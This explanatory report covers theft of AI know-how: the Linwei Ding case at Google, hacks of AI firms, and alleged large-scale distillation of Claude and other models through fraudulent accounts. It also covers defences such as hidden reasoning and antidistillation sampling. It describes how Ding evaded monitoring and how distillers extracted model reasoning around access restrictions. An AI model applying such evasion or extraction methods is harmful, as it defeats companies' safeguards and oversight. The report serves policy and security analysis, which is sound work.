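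In a criminal case from October 2026, federal prosecutors charged a former engineer on OpenAI's product team with hiding a recording device inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. They allege that he wanted to record confidential discussions of the company's AI technology. A judge has kept him in custody after prosecutors cited his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports. If the allegations are true, he was after insights simple enough to leak through conversation. Another case, that of the Google engineer Linwei Ding, involved theft on behalf of a foreign venture.

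The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly out of concern that they might reveal confidential information. The Information reported the same month that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely because the company or its parent was holding their passports. These restrictions also make it harder for American companies to recruit these researchers.

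Chinese developers have been slower to withhold their models' weights. In September 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, without its weights, though it continued to publish those of smaller models. But Z.ai and Moonshot were still releasing the weights of their leading models in mid-2026. Open weights help a company with few customers abroad win users, but the company may have less reason to release them as its models become good enough to sell.

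### Whether secrecy pays

Secrecy can lengthen a company's lead, but delaying publication probably adds little to it. If better methods halve computing needs about every eight months, a competitor whose methods were all six months out of date would need roughly 1.7 times as much computing for the same result. One company's embargo has a much smaller effect, because competitors keep making their own discoveries and learning from everyone else's. An embargo helps most with techniques that outsiders cannot see in the product, and only while the people who know them stay at the company.

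Internal restrictions can protect more, but they slow down the company's own research. A researcher without access to a project may repeat an experiment that failed last month, or not know that a colleague has already solved her problem. No company has published a measurement of this slowdown. If restrictions slowed research by a tenth, the company would lose about five weeks a year, and would gain only if they set its competitors back by more than that. The case for restricting a few projects that are both valuable and hard to detect is therefore much stronger than the case for restricting everything.

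Secrecy also makes it harder to recruit and keep researchers, who build their reputations by publishing. One former DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a career killer. A company that restricts publishing may therefore lose researchers, and what they know, to a competitor. Higher pay can make up for some of this, but Li left xAI even though it had awarded him shares worth millions of dollars.

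Much of the remaining harm falls on outsiders. Independent researchers have a harder time checking unpublished methods for safety problems, and a company can use trade secrecy to resist disclosing information that the public has an interest in. California now requires AI developers to publish information about their training data. xAI sued to block the law at the end of 2025, but a federal judge rejected its request in March 2026 because it had not shown that the law would expose any trade secrets (Law360, *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta*, 2025). xAI has appealed that decision too (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026).

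## The theft of Google's AI documents by Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential documents about its AI supercomputers in May 2022, while he was looking for work in China, and later founded a company there. A jury convicted him in January 2026, but the judge threw out half of the convictions because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to benefit the Chinese government. The public record of how Ding copied the documents and what he did next is unusually detailed because his case went to a full criminal trial, whereas Judge Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI before either side had to produce its evidence.

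### What he copied

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that let thousands of chips operate as one supercomputer. A large model does not fit on a single chip, so engineers split the work among many chips, which must exchange results at high speed. Ding worked with both Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which Google uses to train its Gemini models.

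According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trade secrets he stole covered:

- the design of Google's TPU chips and systems, and of its GPU systems
- the software that lets the chips communicate and carry out tasks
- the software that coordinates thousands of chips during training
- the SmartNIC, a network card that Google designed for fast communication inside its supercomputers

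According to The Wire China, Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Drive folder. He uploaded the first 129 files on 21 May 2022. By the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600, about half of the eventual total, and he continued until spring 2023.

Reports differ on the size of the theft because their figures cover different things. The largest figures come from the government's total, which Courthouse News reports in *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

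| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Files in the original indictment of March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | Files in the expanded indictment of February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything he uploaded, according to prosecutors |
| 2,425 pages | Pages that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |
| 105 | Separate trade secrets that prosecutors said he took |

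Even the last figure is higher than what the jury accepted. Ding's lawyers wrote in a motion, quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026), that the jury had found 97 of 112 alleged trade secrets unproven. Their total is slightly higher than the 105 that prosecutors usually gave. That would leave 15, which was still enough to convict him on every count.

### Rongshu and Zhisuan

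Ding had started messaging a recruiter in China in August 2020. In 2021 and early 2022, the recruiter put him in touch with six companies. Meituan turned him down because it thought he had too little experience in GPU development. The feedback from another interview was that Google builds most of its infrastructure itself, so its employees may not adapt well elsewhere.

In April 2022, the recruiter introduced Ding to Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up then working on data security. The two spoke in May, the month of the first uploads. In June, Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan ($14,000) a month, and he accepted but stayed at Google.

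That August, Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's software team about Google's intranet. Ding preferred to wait until he was back in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but "knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job." But American trade-secret law also protects secret methods that an engineer remembers.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the two men turned to large language models. By February 2023 they were planning to buy many chips, preferably Nvidia's A100 or H100, and build a supercomputer that could train such a model. They tried to raise $5–8 million from leading Chinese investors, but none of the firms they met that April invested. One of them, Sinovation Ventures, wanted a fuller technical explanation before it could judge whether the plan was feasible. Ding left Rongshu in late April.

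He then applied to MiraclePlus, a start-up programme run by the former Microsoft executive Lu Qi. Prosecutors said he lied to get in. They said the product video he submitted showed him explaining technology Google had built. He also listed a Google vice-president as a reference, with an email address that he controlled. MiraclePlus admitted him in August 2023, and in October he set up Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, with two full-time employees and one part-timer.

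In November, Ding presented the company to investors in Beijing. In his slides, he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of AI chips. He also proposed to replicate Google's platform, upgrade it and adapt it to Chinese conditions. Zhisuan's list of prospective customers included the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon and Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai. Ding had told Lu that Lingang would invest 10 million yuan if Lu also took part.

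### Why Google did not notice

Google noticed nothing until December 2023, more than 18 months after Ding's first upload, although it had safeguards that should have caught him sooner. According to the original Justice Department indictment, Google restricted sensitive documents to employees who needed them for their work, automatically limited network access for staff travelling to China, and had a system to flag employees who badged in at one place while connecting from another.

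Ding evaded part of Google's monitoring by pasting text from files into notes. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed the authors' names and folder labels that the monitoring software used to recognise confidential files. The software that tracks uploads and downloads records about six million events a day. While Ding was in China, an intern swiped Ding's badge at the office at his request. His laptop's internet address showed that he was abroad, but Google did not notice the mismatch.

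In early December, Google's security staff noticed 66 files that Ding had uploaded. Some contained information about employees, so the staff suspected that he was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. On 8 December, an investigator video-called Ding, who was in China, where it was the middle of the night. Ding denied that he had or wanted another job. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents from his own devices, and the investigator closed the case without knowing about the other 14,000 pages.

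According to the Justice Department, Ding downloaded the stolen documents to his personal computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he apparently downloaded them after signing the statement.

Google discovered Ding's theft only because someone outside the company told it about his presentation in Beijing. Its investigators then checked his laptop's activity logs, which had recorded the uploads all along. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, a day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

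### Why the espionage convictions failed

The trial took place in San Francisco before Judge Vince Chhabria. After less than three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each crime for every category of secret.

For the theft charges, prosecutors could rely on Ding's wish to benefit himself and Zhisuan, but for economic espionage they had to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Ding argued before the trial that espionage also requires a government sponsor, but Chhabria rejected this because the statute contains no such requirement, Courthouse News reported.

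He was still sceptical of the charge in June 2025, when he wrote that the claim that Ding wanted to benefit China rather than himself "seems dubious", according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

The espionage case failed mainly because of timing. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets by uploading them between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards. At a hearing in June 2026, they argued that he could have planned this from the start. Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in the autumn.

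Prosecutors also pointed to the download in December 2023. By then Ding was courting state-owned companies and had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he wanted to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. This was a stronger argument, but Chhabria did not think prosecutors had told the jury that the download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer said they could have solved the problem at trial "with a few sentences."

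Chhabria upheld the theft convictions on 29 June. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage charges. He wrote that nothing at trial tied Ding's colleagues in China to the government, and that at most Ding had decided by late 2023 to "make money off the Chinese government," according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

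After the verdict, an FBI official claimed that Ding stole the secrets "on behalf of China's government." No conviction now supports that claim, and prosecutors never needed to prove it. The Chinese state could still have gained from the theft despite the acquittal. If Ding had built his platform for state-owned customers, they would have benefited whatever his motives were.

### Sentence, sanctions and appeals

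On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that less than two weeks earlier, the judge's acquittal order had described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, though Ding's copying was more systematic than his plans for using the documents.

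Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution. Mint puts the fine at $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500.

On 19 October, the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus, under a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. Ding's lawyers say Zhisuan is defunct, so the sanctions mainly affect MiraclePlus, which has backed some of China's most promising start-ups. The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Trial evidence shows that Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 to give MiraclePlus 7% of Zhisuan, but he may never have received the money.

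The Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said the country's AI progress had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. The Justice Department is appealing against the espionage acquittals. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

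### What the documents were worth to someone else

Nobody has shown that anyone used the documents. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded them or even opened them after uploading them. The closest they came to showing use was the product video, which a MiraclePlus executive watched and which, according to prosecutors, presented Google's technology as Ding's. The theft charges did not require proof of use, because the crime was taking the secrets with the intention of benefiting from them.

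The documents described how to build and run a very large computing system. They would not have given a recipient chips, a trained model or a team of engineers, so their value depends on who received them.

Zhisuan itself could have done little with the stolen documents. It had three employees besides its founder and no known supply of AI chips, and since 2022 the United States had restricted sales to China of the Nvidia chips Ding and Yuan had wanted. The documents might have helped Ding answer investors' technical questions, but his years at Google were probably a better selling point.

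A large Chinese company that already had thousands of GPUs could have gained more. It could have compared Google's methods for connecting and coordinating chips with its own and perhaps avoided some failed experiments. The material on GPU systems would have been the easiest to apply, because other companies use the same chips. Much of the rest was specific to Google, whose hardware and software are designed to work together.

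The TPU documents would have shown a chip designer which designs Google had settled on. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) notes that some of the allegedly stolen blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft, which also design their own chips, and to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. But the recipient would still have had to design its own chip, find a factory able to make it and write the software to run it. By then, Google would have moved on to newer TPUs.

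Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, thought it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. He is probably right about the whole system, but the documents could still save a capable competitor time and money. The jury's rejection of most of the alleged secrets is better evidence that prosecutors overstated what Ding took.

These documents differed greatly from the concept of a reasoning model on RAND's six properties. They were long, hard to infer from Google's products and hard to transfer to another company's systems. Ding could not have passed them on in a conversation, so he had to copy thousands of pages and left a lot of evidence.

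### Insiders and compartmentalisation

Google had given Ding access to much of what he took, so he did not have to break in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an attacker could obtain algorithmic insights, many of which do not involve hacking. The experts they consulted rated using human sources and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staffing and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Employees can also give away secrets by accident, in casual conversation or in a conference talk. The ratings are expert judgements about what would work, and nobody knows how often such thefts happen.

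Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, which means dividing information, staff and computer systems so that few people know the whole of anything important. OpenAI's tents are an example. The restrictions cover more and become stricter at each level from SL2 to SL5, because guarding only a few especially valuable secrets would leave too much exposed.

Ding's case shows the limits of this defence. Google already restricted access to its sensitive documents, and two days after he resigned, its intranet blocked him from opening some of them. But he needed many others for his job. Stricter compartments might have reduced the number of documents he could take, but Google would still have needed to notice that he was taking them. Blocking uploads from work laptops to personal cloud accounts would probably have stopped his method, though he could still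 have photographed his screen.

SL3, the level meant to stop most insiders, adds a formal system for classifying data, a programme for detecting insider threats, and separate network segments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think an ordinary company could probably put these measures in place.

The top two levels would change how a company works. Researchers would work in isolated facilities, shielded so that outsiders couldn't pick up signals from electronic equipment. They would undergo government-standard vetting and accept limits on their communications and travel. The company would also have to divide information among its suppliers. Some of this may be impossible without government help. Facilities, vetting programmes and supplier checks take so long to set up that the researchers advise any company that might need them to start planning now.

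They expect these restrictions to harm productivity more than similar protection for weights would, because researchers work with insights all day. Protecting all of a company's insights at SL4 or SL5 would therefore slow its work greatly. It would have been an excessive response to Ding's theft, since better monitoring could have caught him. The argument for such strict protection is based on the threat from states.

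### Break-ins and the role of states

Outsiders have also tried to steal AI companies' know-how by hacking. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Compartmentalisation is meant to limit this sort of leak, since a single forum gave the hacker access to many people's discussions.

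OpenAI told its staff about the breach in April 2023 but did not inform the FBI. Its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The company has not published evidence for this, so outsiders cannot check it.

China is a more plausible suspect in a later case. In May 2024, the security company Proofpoint described an email campaign against fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. The emails asked for help with an AI tool and carried an attachment that would have given the attackers control of the recipient's computer. Proofpoint thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. That October, OpenAI disclosed that a group it called SweetSpecter, and suspected of being based in China, had sent such emails to its employees. It said the attempt failed. Neither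 company showed that a government had directed the group, and the group's suspected location does not establish this.

There is no public proof that a government directed anyone in these cases, or the former OpenAI engineer with alleged Saudi ties who is accused of bugging a conference room. A government can encourage theft without directing it. The FBI has warned that Chinese talent programmes, like the one Ding applied to, give people an incentive to steal foreign technology. Ding applied only after he had finished uploading the trade secrets, so his application is weak evidence that the programme prompted the theft. But he clearly expected officials to value what he had learned at Google.

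Known cases are a poor guide to how often states succeed at stealing AI secrets. Google found out about Ding from a tip, and OpenAI kept its breach from the public for more than a year. A competent intelligence service would be harder to detect than either intruder, and a company that detected one might have good reasons not to disclose it.

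## Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, does not require an insider or a break-in. In 2026, American companies and officials accused six Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale. China's government calls it ordinary practice.

### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its coding assistant to repair software as well as a competitor's does. It first chooses requests that the competitor's model (the teacher) handles well and its own model (the student) does not, since the student learns little from answers it could have written itself. It sends the requests to the teacher, saves the answers and filters them. For code, a program can run the tests and discard repairs that fail. Essays are harder to filter, and another model may have to judge them.

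The student then learns to reproduce the remaining answers. It reads a request and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time, while the training software adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(last token)]

Here p is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher wrote, given the request and the answer so far. A token to which the student gave a probability of 90% adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one it gave 1% adds 4.6. Google researchers introduced a richer version in 2015, in which the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible output. A company can do that with its own models, but a competitor usually gets only the teacher's text.

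Even a small set of answers can be useful for training. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Reuters reported the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

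A student model learns more from answers that show reasoning than from short ones. The bare answer to a competition problem may be a single number, with no indication of how to find it. A worked solution gives the student thousands of tokens to predict, including examples of when to check a step or abandon an approach. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Qwen on only 1,000 problems with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models, and its AIME score rose from 27% to 50%. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that students learned nearly as well from reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. They learned much less well when the steps were shuffled, so they were apparently learning how to organise an argument.

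The teacher can also score the student's own attempts. Reinforcement learning then uses those scores to train the student, so the student isn't limited to imitating what the teacher wrote.

Much distillation is uncontroversial. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly lets others train on the model's answers, as Nvidia did for some of its own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing ones, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Disputed distillation uses the same training method but breaks these terms, allegedly through accounts opened under false pretences.

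### The American allegations

Anthropic made the most detailed early accusation on 23 February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies:

- DeepSeek, with over 150,000 exchanges, collected examples of reasoning, used Claude to grade answers, and had it write censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions.
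- Moonshot, with over 3.4 million, concentrated on coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). It later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.
- MiniMax, with over 13 million, concentrated on coding agents. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, other companies' observations of the same actors. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is the right kind of evidence, but Anthropic only described it publicly, so outsiders cannot check the attribution or the counts. That same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had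 developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

The White House followed on 23 April with a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. He wrote that the government "has information indicating" that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models, PC Gamer reports. According to ASIS International's account of the memo, the copied models appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, but the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports his view that they lack the originals' full capabilities.

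In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign against it so far. Avcioglu (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude AI model*, puts the alleged campaign at 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*, Anthropic claimed the aim was to help Alibaba reach Mythos Preview's capabilities. But Anthropic had restricted that model to selected organisations, so most of the exchanges were probably with other Claude models.

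In July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. Kratsios defended "legitimate AI distillation" and objected only to large-scale, covert distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

The National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made the broadest accusation on 8 September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, and they call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development.

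The advisory lists the models that each company allegedly used, but some of its details cannot be right as written. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, a month before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the oldest Claude model on the list. The agencies may have meant DeepSeek's later updates to R1 and V3, but the list also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to use. The central accusation could still be true, since the agencies may have good intelligence that they summarised carelessly, but these mistakes make it harder to accept the remaining details on trust.

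The claim about the Chinese state is weaker still. The agencies say only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that the government directed them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction. Reuters found documents in which Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but a government can promote the technique without approving of the use of false accounts.

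### The Chinese replies

China's embassy in Washington called the April memo's claims "pure slander". After the September advisory, the commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and of trying to monopolise computing power, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

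Chinese officials were more accommodating in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

None of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment on it, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Alibaba had also not responded when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on Anthropic's letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who thinks the accusations are meant to hold back China's technology.

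DeepSeek gave a more specific answer in 2025, during the peer review of its R1 paper in *Nature*. Its researchers denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's base model included many answers from OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. Outsiders can verify neither this denial nor Anthropic's accusation.

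The charge of double standards is partly fair. OpenAI says Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The American agencies have issued no advisory about that. American developers have also trained on other people's work without permission, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. But none of this rebuts the allegation about fraudulent accounts, which would break Anthropic's terms whatever the customer's nationality.

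### How much distillation explains

The day before Kratsios's memo, Helen Toner gave the Senate Judiciary Committee a more cautious assessment. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and was on OpenAI's board until 2023. In her written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she accepted that there is strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models, but thought it unlikely that distillation is the only or even the main reason they are so close behind.

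Toner argues that distillation supplies only part of what a developer needs. It mainly produces training data, which lets a company shorten or skip some stages of development. The company still needs chips, a base model and people who know how to train it. Toner points out that Chinese researchers are innovative, and that rivals have other ways to get training data. Two weeks before she testified, hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

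The three agencies disagree about how central distillation is, and they cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. To put the scale in context, the table compares each allegation with published figures for post-training data. DeepSeek reported using 1.5 million examples to post-train V3 and about 800,000 to train R1 after its initial reinforcement learning. Alibaba reported over 1 million for Qwen2.5, and Z.ai reported "millions" for GLM-4.5. The table also uses V3's figure as a rough comparison for Moonshot and MiniMax.

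| Company | Alleged volume | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 exchanges | 1.5 million examples for V3; 800,000 for R1 | 10% to 19% |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million exchanges | V3's 1.5 million | About 2 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million exchanges | V3's 1.5 million | About 9 times |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges | Over 1 million for Qwen2.5 | Up to 29 times |
| Z.ai | Billions of tokens | Millions of examples for GLM-4.5 | Possibly a large share |
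| StepFun | No total given | – | Unknown |

DeepSeek's alleged copying from Claude was therefore small. The exchanges could have helped with particular skills or with grading, but they could hardly have been the core of DeepSeek's development. How much DeepSeek took from OpenAI's models is not public, and its own earlier research could also explain R1's reasoning.

The alleged volumes for MiniMax and Alibaba are large enough to matter a great deal. The number of training examples was probably smaller, because a coding agent may exchange dozens of messages with its user's computer to finish one task. At 50 exchanges per task, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to 260,000 tasks, Alibaba's 28.8 million to 576,000 and Moonshot's 3.4 million to 68,000. Filtering would shrink these totals further. Some exchanges may not have been distillation, since the American agencies say that MiniMax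 also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software.

The comparisons are also imperfect. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and newer models may use much more post-training data. A dataset that Nvidia published in 2025 has over 30 million examples, which is more than the number of exchanges any single company is accused of.

Distilled answers cannot replace pre-training. If each of Alibaba's exchanges contained 5,000 tokens of answers, they would total 144 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba pre-trained Qwen3. Moonshot is accused of using Fable 5's answers to train Kimi K3, but they could probably have contributed only to the last stages of training, because Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and K3 was available by late July.

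The answers are cheap, however. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have cost about $1 million at the $15 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, on the same assumption about length and not counting the cost of sending the requests. That is less than 1% of MiniMax's annual spending on research computing. The agencies object that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of distilled data. The fees for 150,000 exchanges would barely change that figure, so the objection makes sense only if it refers to what American companies spent on building the teacher models. DeepSeek had already stated that the figure covered only V3's final training and excluded earlier research.

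### What the student keeps and loses

A student model can keep much of its teacher's ability in the subjects it was trained on. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers solved 72.6% of AIME problems, compared with 79.8% for R1. When Guo, Yang and colleagues instead trained a model of the same size with large-scale reinforcement learning, it solved only 47%. A company with a modest model may gain more from a good teacher's answers than from its own reinforcement learning. But this student was trained on R1's full reasoning, and American companies usually hide their models' reasoning.

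Outside those subjects, the results are less consistent. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought these models were about as good as ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed little or no improvement on tasks that were rare in the training data. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. Their base models were weak by later standards, so the result may apply less to a company that already has a strong one.

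*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of Qwen3-14B trained only on mathematics, one to imitate worked solutions and the other with reinforcement learning. The model that imitated solutions often got worse at unrelated tasks, while the one trained with reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1, by contrast, reported that student models trained only on mathematics also improved on open-ended questions. How much carries over seems to depend on the base model and the mix of training data, and a frontier developer would combine distilled answers with a lot of other data.

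A student model that has lost some of its teacher's ability in distillation should do well on familiar tests and worse on new ones. Chinese open-weight models fit this pattern, but tuning them to public benchmarks could produce it without distillation. A better test would be to train the same model with and without the disputed answers, but only the accused companies could run it.

Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible, because a student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data contains such refusals. Some safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers, so the student would never learn them.

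A student can also pick up other traits from data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but only if both models had started from the same base. Claude and Qwen have different bases, so this effect should not occur between them.

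### Defences and their costs

Hiding the reasoning, as OpenAI has done since o1-preview, is the simplest defence. The final answers and the commands that a coding agent issues are still useful training data. Hidden reasoning also makes the product less useful to customers who want to check how the model reached its answer.

Companies also check who their customers are and look for suspicious use. Anthropic has tightened verification for education, research and start-up accounts, and has built software to spot coordinated activity and attempts to extract a model's reasoning. Copying is hard to spot by looking at accounts one at a time. In the Alibaba case, the 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts over 45 days averaged about 26 a day per account, which is unremarkable for a programmer.

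The American agencies go further and recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, or switch them to a weaker model, without telling them. The agencies say companies should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way of knowing it. Toner also warns that strict measures against misuse will flag legitimate activity and make American products less competitive.

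Altering the answers can also make the model worse. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to change how a model chooses its words so that its reasoning is less useful to a student model trained on it. The method worked in tests, but stronger protection made the original model less accurate. Wrong answers alone may do little to prevent copying, since student models learned well from flawed reasoning in Li and colleagues' experiments.

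Because each company sees only part of a campaign, American developers have begun to share reports of suspected distillation. According to Fudan University, they do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agencies want cloud providers and resellers to join in, but SecureWorld points out that the agencies did not say who would organise this or what legal protection participants would have. Toner favours this kind of sharing because it also helps against other threats, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks.

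The law offers less help, because distillation itself is not illegal and breaking a product's terms of use is normally a matter of contract. Toner thinks that using a model's answers to recreate a competitor's training data might count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means, but the developer would have to explain how something it sells to millions of customers is still secret. Even a successful claim would be hard to enforce against a company in China.

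American policy has so far been mostly warnings. The April memo told government departments to share intelligence with AI developers and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but it announced no sanctions, according to The Next Web. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. The bill would require the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

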